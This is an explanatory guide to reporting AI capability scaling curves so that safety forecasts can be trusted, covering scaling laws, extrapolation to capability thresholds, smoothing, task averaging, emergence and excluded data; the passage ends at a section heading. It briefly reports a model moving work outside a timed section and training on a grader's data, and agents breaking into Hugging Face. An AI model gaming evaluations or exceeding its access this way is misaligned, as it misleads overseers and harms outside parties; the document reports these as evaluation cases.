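# How to Report Capability Scaling Results So That Safety Forecasts Can Be Trusted

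## Capability scaling curves and their use in safety decisions

A capability scaling curve relates what AI models can do to a measure of their scale, which may be the computing power used to train them, their size, or their release date. Each point represents one model, and researchers fit a curve through the points. To make a forecast, they extrapolate, extending the curve past the last point. AI companies and governments use these curves to judge how soon models will be able to do something dangerous, such as run a cyberattack without human help, and how much time there is to prepare.

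The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a chart of this kind for hacking. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction and does not show when models will reach any particular threshold. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra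 have since beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built for attack tests.

### Curves of training loss

Much of the confidence in scaling curves comes from work on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers describe it with a formula called a scaling law, usually a power law. They fit the formula to results at several scales and use it to predict results at larger ones. In a power law, every tenfold increase in scale shrinks a quantity by the same factor. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, apply this to the excess loss, the part above a floor that no amount of scale removes. With an exponent of 0.35, a tenfold increase in scale leaves about 45% of the excess loss.

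The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

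*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to a reconstructed part of the same data and found E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these values give a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor, E. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would lower the loss to about 1.89, but would need roughly a hundred times the computing power.

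Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to predict that the computing budget of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, could have trained a better model, one a quarter of the size with four times the text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. The fitting method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). For safety purposes, though, loss has a shortcoming, because a fall from 1.97 to 1.89 does not show whether the model can break into a hospital network.

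### Curves of task performance

Safety forecasts therefore mostly rest on scores in tests of particular tasks, and these scores are less regular than loss. A percentage cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a score plotted against scale tends to trace an S. It stays flat while the test is too hard, rises steeply, then flattens near the top. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) fits such S-curves in two ways. The first fits the curve directly from scale to test score. The second fits a straight line from scale to a general measure of ability, such as a rating built from users' votes between pairs of answers, and then an S-curve from that measure to the test score.

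A general measure also avoids the ceiling of any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from 38 tests and 179 models into one index, on which the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year. Time horizons have no fixed ceiling either, but the tasks used to measure them do. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models it tested did so well that AISI could calculate their horizons only by limiting how much text each model could process per task.

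The choice of horizontal axis matters as much. A developer planning a training run knows how much computing power (compute) the run will use and can predict its performance from a curve against compute. Outsiders usually cannot, because most leading developers no longer publish the figure, so Pimpale and colleagues used release dates instead. They concede that a date does not itself affect performance, and treat it as a stand-in for the combined effect of growth in compute and improvements in training methods. A forecast based on release dates therefore assumes that both will continue at their recent pace, and it will not reflect a chip shortage or a sudden increase in spending until new models appear.

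In these tests, release date nevertheless predicted the best models' scores well. When the forecasts used users' ratings as an intermediate step, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points from release date and 19.7 from compute. When they predicted scores directly, the errors were similar, at 12.5 points from release date and 11.9 from compute. Few models were at the frontier at any one time, so these comparisons are noisy.

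Forecasting a date from a curve plotted against compute also requires an estimate of how fast compute will grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes between 15 and 20 months. Pimpale and colleagues cite a slower rate for large training runs, one doubling in about nine months, at which a tenfold increase takes about 30 months. The choice of growth rate therefore shifts the forecast by about 10 to 15 months for each tenfold increase in compute, even if the capability curve stays the same.

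### From a curve to a date

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator has said it will require extra safeguards. Anthropic published the first company policy built on such thresholds in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now draw on these policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

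To turn a curve into a forecast, a developer finds the date when the curve crosses a capability threshold and plans to have safeguards working by then. However, most thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one capability threshold in Anthropic's framework had a numerical definition, and that one concerned the speed of AI progress rather than a level of skill. Somebody therefore has to decide which test score will represent an ability such as attacking well-defended systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes scores, fixed in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but adds that the scores alone do not establish that it has.

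With a score chosen, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that capability grows exponentially, so that it makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Call today's level on the fitted line k, the threshold K, and the doubling time in months T. After t months capability stands at k × 2^(t/T). Setting that equal to K and solving for t gives

months until crossing = T × log₂(K/k)

and the crossing date is today's date plus that number of months. The logarithm is just the number of doublings still to go.

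In December 2026, a hypothetical developer's best model has a time horizon of 2 hours, and the developer has decided that a horizon of 32 hours would count as dangerous. That threshold is four doublings away. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, it will reach the threshold in 16 months, in April 2028. If it doubles every 7 months, it will take 28 months, until April 2029. Over a short stretch of noisy data, the two trends might be hard to tell apart by eye.

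In this formula, an error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, so it affects forecasts for distant thresholds most. AISI's doubling-time estimates of 8 and 4.7 months, made three months apart, would put a threshold four doublings away at 32 months and just under 19 months respectively. A factor-of-two error in today's level, or in the score that stands for the threshold, shifts the date by one doubling time however far away the threshold is.

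Whether 16 or 28 months is enough depends on what has to happen in that time. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that developers usually plan to test for precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous one, and to pause if they find any until precautions are in place. The plan fails if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the time between tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a method for predicting that gap, and that forecasters don't yet have a track record that would justify trusting them.

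Some developers act on a trend without naming a date. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models' scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI expected the rise to continue and decided to plan as though each new model could reach the High level. Two scores are little evidence for a curve, but they were probably enough to justify caution, because after such a large rise in three months the test had little room left to provide further warning.

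### What a wrong date costs

If a forecast puts the crossing of a capability threshold too late, a dangerous model will exist before its safeguards are finished. OpenAI was close to that position in the summer of 2026. In August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that during the summer the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and kept a significant number of Astra workloads stopped until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by its own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so the threshold does not explain all of the delay.

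A forecast that predicts a capability too early wastes money and damages the forecaster's credibility. OpenAI's monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, so a developer that installs such a system a year before it is needed wastes a year of that compute and slows its research. Officials who are told that models will cross a threshold in 2028, and then see nothing happen, will discount the next warning, even though it may be correct.

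For the most dangerous capabilities, forecasting the arrival date too late is a much worse error than forecasting it too early. If the forecast date is the median of the possible dates, a developer who finishes the safeguards on that date has an even chance of being late. Planners should therefore aim for an earlier date, with a larger margin when the range of possible dates is wider.

Several past forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a 2021 forecast that put most of the probability on a best score between 44% and 57% on a broad test of knowledge by June 2022. The Chinchilla model of Hoffmann and colleagues reached 67.5% that spring. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecaster's guess that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. A model released two and a half months after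 the previous leader then reached about 12 hours, up from five. These cases show how quickly a forecast can go out of date, but they do not establish an average error, because people write about their misses more readily than their hits.

### Checking a forecast, and where it can go wrong

A confidence interval helps show how far to trust a fitted curve by giving a range for an estimated quantity, such as the slope. The narrower the range, the more precise the estimate. Ho and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so a threshold three years away at the estimated rate could be 30 to 44 months away across that interval.

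The bootstrap is a way of estimating uncertainty by refitting the curve many times on data resampled, with replacement, from the original data. Pimpale and colleagues did this 10,000 times to get a spread of dates on which models might reach a 90% success rate.

A held-out test checks a fitted curve against data that were not used to fit it. For forecasts, the held-out data should come from models released after those used for fitting. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted their curves to the oldest group, and predicted the next group's results. They then repeated this, adding one group at a time to the fitting data.

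Evaluators turn raw test results into a published date in four steps, and any of them can distort the forecast. First, they prepare the scores, deciding how hard to push each model and whether to average or smooth the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of one set of software problems with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62.2% with the best publicly known set-up. Second, they choose which points to plot. A chart may include every model or only those that set a record on release, and it may leave out runs that failed. Third, they fit a curve, which means picking a shape as well as a slope. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the software counterpart of AISI's chart, uses an exponential, but an S-curve can follow the same early points closely before it bends away. Fourth, they state the uncertainty. If a chart shows only the 4-month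 line, readers can't tell that the data would also have allowed the 7-month one.

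## Smoothing, averaging and choice of metric

Raw test scores vary by chance, so researchers usually smooth them, average them or convert them to another scale before fitting a capability scaling curve.

### Smoothing within a training run

Developers record a model's loss every few steps during training. The recorded loss fluctuates because some batches of text are harder to predict than others. Hoffmann and colleagues smoothed each run's loss curve and then interpolated it to estimate the values between the recorded ones. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, and they fitted a power law to the model sizes of those runs.

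Those 1,500 points came from far fewer runs, four for each model size, and interpolation adds no information. Checkpoints from one run are not independent either. They share the same random starting values, order of training text and settings, so if one is unusually good, the others probably are too. If n checkpoints have a pairwise correlation of r, they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs. Ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 carry as much as about 1.2 runs, and a researcher who counts them as ten will draw error bars nearly three times too narrow.

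A checkpoint is also a poor stand-in for a finished model. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, near the end of a run, and this reduces the loss further. A checkpoint taken halfway through a run therefore has a higher loss than a finished model whose full run was half as long. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2, and they think this effect contributed to the earlier mistake. Their own smoothing probably did little harm, because the points they selected all came from the last 15% of a run. When they used only the losses at the end of each run, the exponent for model size was 0.49 instead of 0.50.

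Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, relied on smoothing more heavily. In reinforcement learning a model learns by trial and reward, and its learning curves are very noisy. Their fitting method gave poor results unless the curves mostly rose, so they smoothed the curves, looked at them, and adjusted the smoothing where necessary. They also left out the start of training, typically at least the first 1/64, and more if the early points skewed the fit. They published these steps and their code, so others can repeat the work. Even so, a researcher who adjusts the smoothing after seeing the fit may keep adjusting until the trend looks clean, without meaning to mislead anyone. Hilton and colleagues also warn that the lines in one of their charts pass exactly through the points because the points came from the fit, so the match is not evidence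 that the fit is good.

Other researchers take the median score of the last several checkpoints, which protects against one freak result. If the model is still improving quickly, the median describes an earlier and weaker version. Checkpoint scores of 20, 22, 25, 31 and 38% have a median of 25%, but the developer will release the model that scored 38%. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that only 29 reported which checkpoints they had used. When they refitted scaling laws with different selections of checkpoints, the results changed. Including checkpoints from the middle of training only sometimes made the fit more stable.

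### Smoothing across successive models

Applying a moving average across a series of models has the same effect as smoothing a single run. Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold at a 30% pass rate on 100 hacking tasks and tests five successive models on them.

| Model | Pass rate | Average of last three | Median of last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – | – |
| 2 | 2% | – | – |
| 3 | 3% | 2.3% | 2% |
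| 4 | 2% | 2.3% | 2% |
| 5 | 40% | 15% | 3% |

The fifth model has already crossed the threshold, but the average is only halfway there and the median barely moves. A straight line through the three averages reaches 30% about 2.7 models later. If the developer releases a model every three months, the chart shows the crossing eight months in the future.

Chance cannot explain the fifth score, because a model with a true pass rate of 2% would almost never pass 40 of 100 tasks. Averaging removes noise when the scores are repeated measurements of one thing, but these scores come from five different models.

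Even on a steady trend, an average of the last k points lags behind by (k − 1)/2 points, so a three-model average is one model out of date. Researchers can correct for this kind of lag by shifting the average. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) logged an average of the training loss every 20 steps, shifted it by half that interval, and checked the smoothed curve against the loss on separate text. The usual alternative is to centre each average on its point, using values from both sides, but this is impossible for the newest model because the later models don't exist yet.

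### Averaging over tasks

Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and the pass rate on the most dangerous one rises from 0 to 80% while the other 19 stay the same. The mean rises by four points, which looks like ordinary progress.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that averages over many tasks follow smooth curves, while some individual tasks level off and others get worse with scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding in *Small-Scale Experiments* that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

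Averaging also throws away information that would improve a forecast. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict language models' accuracy on 66 tasks after seeing the first 20% of each training run. Their network, which used each model's predictions for individual tokens, was off by 1.99 percentage points on average. Conventional S-curves based on the average loss were off by 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss. A version of the network that used only the average loss also did worse than the full one.

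One skill can replace another while the overall trend stays smooth. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play the computer game Craftax. The agents first learned to fight enemies, then discovered that entering a dungeon earned more, and stopped fighting. Smaller models did better than larger ones over part of the range, although the trend over the whole range favoured larger models.

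### Composite indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, uses the method of Ho and colleagues. They adapted it from item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. For model m and benchmark b,

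expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score 73% when α is 1 and 98% when α is 4. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

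The main advantage is that models need not have taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, which covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but models that took several benchmarks link the rest together. The result also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithm among models with both measures.

The index gives each model a single number, which can hide uneven abilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Similarly, a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but ordinary at everything else would have an ordinary index. Ho and colleagues also used each benchmark's average score, because results on individual questions were often unavailable, so a sudden gain on a few dangerous questions is diluted before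 the index is calculated. The benchmarks' weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, questions whether the index's units mean anything. The size of an improvement that counts as one unit depends on the S-shaped formula used, and other S-shaped formulas could fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis accepts that this matters little for the broad picture, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models.

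A more serious objection is that an index depends on which benchmarks it includes. From 2024, researchers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where newer models are strongest. These tests also separate models more sharply than older tests did. Lewis argues that the new tests could explain some of the index's apparent acceleration that year, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. Although an index is a reasonable guide to the general pace of progress, it is therefore a poor substitute for testing a dangerous ability directly.

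### Tests in which every step must succeed

The choice of metric can change the shape of a curve even without smoothing or averaging. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability p^50.

| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

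On a chart of completed attacks, the model goes from nearly harmless to dangerous, even though its success rate at each step has risen by only nine percentage points. A small test makes the jump look even more abrupt. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 attempts, in which case the chart would show zero.

Real steps are not independent, and agents can sometimes notice a mistake and try again. This makes the result very sensitive to elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. If an agent succeeds at 90% of steps, recognises every failure and can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, it gets through 99% of steps. Its success rate on the whole attack then rises from 0.5% to 60.5%, with no change to the underlying model.

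### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This is alarming for safety because a dangerous ability might arrive without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these sudden gains come from the metric. As a model grows, its loss falls smoothly, so its chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and counts only when all of them are right, accuracy is roughly p^L, which can rise steeply. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), changes much more gradually.

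"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Accuracy on longer answers seemed to jump with model size. When the same answers were rescored by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that need correcting, the improvement was smooth. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

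This is strong evidence that many early reports of emergence depended on how researchers scored the answers. It suggests that forecasters should measure and extrapolate partial progress, then convert the result back into completed tasks. Several later papers show why this approach may not be enough.

**Completed tasks may be what matters.** An attacker who gets through 49 of 50 steps may have achieved nothing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling test, token edit distance was only weakly related to exact matches, which are probably what people care about. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise argues that researchers must consider not only a metric's mathematical form but also whether it reflects real mastery of the task.

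Converting per-step forecasts back to completed tasks also magnifies errors. In the 50-step example, a forecast of 98% success per step, give or take one percentage point, means a 22% to 61% chance of completing the whole attack.

Zheng and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in their game-playing experiments. They replaced the average game score with an Elo rating, a measure from chess based on how often one player beats another. Elo ratings were far easier to extrapolate. With ten times more compute than the fitted data covered, the predictions were off by about 6% in terms of win rates, and with a hundred times more they were about 11% too high. But an Elo rating only compares agents with one another, so someone would still have to work out which rating corresponds to a dangerous level of skill.

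**Some jumps remain when the metric is changed.** *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities the model gave to each answer. All three scores began to improve only after the model's training loss had fallen below a certain level. A forecaster whose models had not reached that level would have had little to extrapolate from, whichever measure they used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, though only in small models.

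*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. That test divides the total gain by a typical gain between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90% get a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergence, even though the score rises 70 points between the last two models. Lourie and colleagues reviewed this literature in October 2026 and concluded that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

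**Identical training recipes can give different abilities.** *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines their starting values and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to handle longer sums and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on luck.

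The split remained under a continuous measure of error. It also appeared across 80 versions of a half-billion-parameter language model, each given a freshly randomised final layer and then trained further. On a multiple-choice exam, one group scored close to zero because it had not learned the answer format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All versions of a model three times larger learned the format.

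Averaging over seeds would have hidden this split. If half the models score 0% and half score 100%, the mean of 50% describes none of them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs to give both the probability that a model acquires the skill in training and how good it will be if it does. Their experiments used small or partly retrained models, and training a frontier model 80 times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how often the largest models split in this way.

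*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, test subsets and prompts, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it. Claims of smooth progress deserve the same checks. A curve that is smooth only when the developer gives partial credit or averages over tasks is weak evidence about when a model will first complete a dangerous task.

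### Undoing the smoothing

A reader who has the raw scores can undo any of these choices, but Li and colleagues found that only 17 of the 51 papers they surveyed had released their scores or checkpoints. Without the scores, a precise description is sometimes enough. In the five-model example, a reader who knows that 15% is the average of the last three scores, and that the two before the newest were 3% and 2%, can recover the newest as 3 × 15 − 3 − 2 = 40%. A reader can't recover it from the median, which would be 3% whether the newest model had scored 4% or 100%.

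For a training curve, readers need to know which points came from separate runs, which checkpoints the researchers used, and how they chose the amount of smoothing. For an average over tasks, readers need the score on each task. For a composite index, they need the benchmark scores behind it and the fitted difficulties and slopes.

For an all-or-nothing test, the reader needs to know the number of steps and, ideally, how far each attempt got. A pass rate of 7.7% implies about 95% success at each step if the task has 50 steps, but only 60% if it has five. Halving the failure rate at each step would raise the pass rate to about 28% on the 50-step task and about 33% on the five-step task.

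## Models, runs and tasks left off the chart

Readers can't recover a score that the researcher never plotted, although they can undo an average if they have the raw scores. Researchers leave out models, training runs and tasks for many reasons, most of them respectable, and each kind of omission tends to shift a forecast in a particular direction.

| Left off the chart | Usual effect on the forecast date | Sound when |
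|---|---|---|
| Smallest models | Earlier, if they all scored near zero and flattened the line | The test is too hard to tell them apart |
| Early checkpoints | Later, because loss falls fastest at the start of a run | The forecast is about finished models |
| An outlier at the end of the series | Later if it was high, earlier if it was low | The researcher finds a fault in the test or the run |
| Models that set no record | Earlier, because a slow year adds no points | The forecast is about the best model available |
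| Unreleased models | Later, because they are often the strongest | The forecast is only about what the public can use |
| Tasks that are too hard | Later, once the best models reach the top of what remains | No model can yet make any progress on them |
| Tasks that are too easy | Either way: progress looks faster, but current scores look lower | Every model in the comparison solves them |
| Public tasks | Later, if newer models saw the answers in training | The answers may have leaked |
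| A model's best score, because of weak elicitation | Later | The aim is to compare models under equal conditions |

Excluding a result is sound if the reason would apply whatever the score was. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two examples. In a test of speeding up training code, the model moved the work outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the trials that failed its checks because their scores did not measure the skill being tested. A researcher who drops a model only because it lies far from the fitted line is using the fit to choose the data, which makes the fit look better than it is.

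Researchers should declare even sound exclusions, because there is usually more than one defensible rule for what to leave out. A researcher with three optional exclusions can draw eight different charts from the same results, and a reader who sees only one can't tell whether the other seven would support the same conclusion. Declaring exclusions takes little work. Medical researchers account for every trial participant in a flow diagram, and a developer could do much the same by stating how many models it tested, how many it plotted and why it dropped the rest.

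### One influential point

Suppose a developer releases five models six months apart. Their scores are on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so each unit is a doubling.

| Model (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in doublings (y) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |

The usual method, least squares, finds the slope by multiplying each model's distance from the average x by its distance from the average y, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared x distances. With all five models, the slope is 14.1/10 = 1.41 doublings per model and the line is y = 1.41x − 0.79. Without the fifth model, the slope is 5.2/5 = 1.04 and the line is y = 1.04x − 0.05.

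For the eighth model, the two lines predict 10.5 and 8.3 doublings. The gap of 2.2 doublings means the predicted capabilities differ by a factor of about 4.7. If the capability threshold is at 10 doublings, the first line reaches it 16 months after the fifth model and the second reaches it after 28 months.

The fifth point affects the forecast so much because it is at the end. Raising its score by one doubling raises the forecast for the eighth model by 1.2 doublings. Raising the third model's score by the same amount raises the forecast by only 0.2 doublings, and raising the first model's score lowers it by 0.8. The newest model therefore has the most influence on the forecast, although evaluators have usually had the least time to test it.

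Neither line is clearly right. The first four scores are all within 0.2 doublings of the lower line, while the fifth is 1.85 above it, so ordinary scatter probably doesn't explain the gap. If the fifth score is a measurement error, the eighth model should reach about 8.3 doublings. If it reflects a one-off jump and the old pace then resumes, the figure is about 10.1. If progress has permanently sped up to 2.8 doublings per model, it is 15.4. Five points are too few to tell which of these is true, but a forecaster can at least show readers how much the forecast depends on the newest model by giving the result with and without it.

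### Refitting scaling laws on fewer runs

Scaling laws for loss are usually fitted to more points than this, but sometimes not many more. Li and colleagues found that the papers that reported how many points they used had between four and several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. Some researchers had dropped their smallest models or early checkpoints. Others had removed runs that did badly because the model was too large for its data or had trained on the same text too many times. The refit of the Chinchilla formula also excluded some outliers.

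Li and colleagues tested how much the selection of runs matters by refitting scaling laws on subsets of runs. They were estimating how many tokens of text a developer should use per model parameter. The rule of thumb from Hoffmann and colleagues is about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. Li and colleagues had three collections of runs: 245 reconstructed from the Chinchilla paper, a set from another replication with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted each collection in full, then refitted it using only models of up to about 100 million parameters, or up to 400 million. They also tried using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, or only runs with at least 22, so that neither subset included the expected answer of 20.

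Dropping all models above 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters. Limiting the range of ratios had a more worrying effect, because it biased the prediction towards the ratios that were kept. For training runs above 10^22 operations, the fit to low-ratio runs predicted a best ratio below 18 tokens per parameter, and the fit to high-ratio runs predicted one above 22. A team that trains models only near the ratio it already believes in may therefore find its belief confirmed.

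In at least one collection, these predictions also went far beyond the data. Training the largest of Li and colleagues' own models took roughly 10^20 operations, about an eightieth of the compute at which the two recommendations diverged. The fits might have looked equally good within the range of the data.

### Charts of record-setters

Many capability charts include only frontier models, which Pimpale and colleagues define as models that no earlier model outscored. They fit the trend over time to frontier models alone, because the best model determines what AI can do at a given date and is the most likely to bring new risks. They use every model to convert general ability into a test score, because they expect that relationship to be the same for weak and strong models. Both choices are sensible, since the right selection depends on what the line is for.

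A chart that shows only record-setting models can hide a slowdown. Suppose new records arrive at months 0, 6 and 12, each double the last, so the fitted doubling time is six months. If no later model beats the third record, the chart looks the same at month 24 as it did at month 12. Adding a point for the unchanged best score at month 24 would lengthen the fitted doubling time to about 12 months.

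Luck also inflates record scores. If five models are equally good and the test has a typical random error of three percentage points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. With 20 such models, it will be about 5.6 points too high. The record can therefore rise by about two points just because companies release more models.

Which kinds of model a chart includes can change the slope even more. Epoch AI reports that the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For models without this kind of reasoning, the figure is 6 points a year. A threshold 14 points away would be reached in one year on the first trend and in more than two on the second. The faster trend is the better guide to what the strongest models will do, but a chart that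 mixes the two groups in changing proportions will show a slope that matches neither trend.

### The GPT-4 coding forecast

Leaving out tasks can matter as much as leaving out models. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well it would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write Python functions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the researchers extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using only information available before training. They fitted the power law

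average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average is over problems. A problem with a 50% pass rate contributes 0.69 to the average and one with a 1% pass rate contributes 4.6, so the average falls as models improve. A single problem with a pass rate of zero would make the average infinite, so OpenAI used only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

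OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six difficulty groups based on how well the smaller models had done. The published chart shows only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI's report gives no figures for those five groups. It gives GPT-4's score on the whole test, 67.0%, but no predicted score.

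OpenAI made this forecast in advance and disclosed the exclusions, so readers can judge how far the success extends. The forecast covers only problems that small models could already solve occasionally. A dangerous task is more likely to start out as one that small models never solve, and the method made no predictions about those.

Excluding tasks whose answers a model may have seen is easier to justify. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. For exams, it also ran a version without the questions GPT-4 had seen, and reported the lower of the two scores. Leaked answers can also inflate a time horizon, especially for newer models, which makes progress look faster than it is.

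Developers also drop tasks from a series when models do too well on them for the results to be useful. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that its models could not greatly speed up AI research. By April 2026, its models had passed nearly all the thresholds, and Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum score because recent models no longer differed on them. In September, it did not run the set on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explained each decision, and a test that every new model passes can no longer rule out danger, but outsiders lost a series of comparable results just as the ability it measured was becoming a concern.

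### Weak elicitation as missing data

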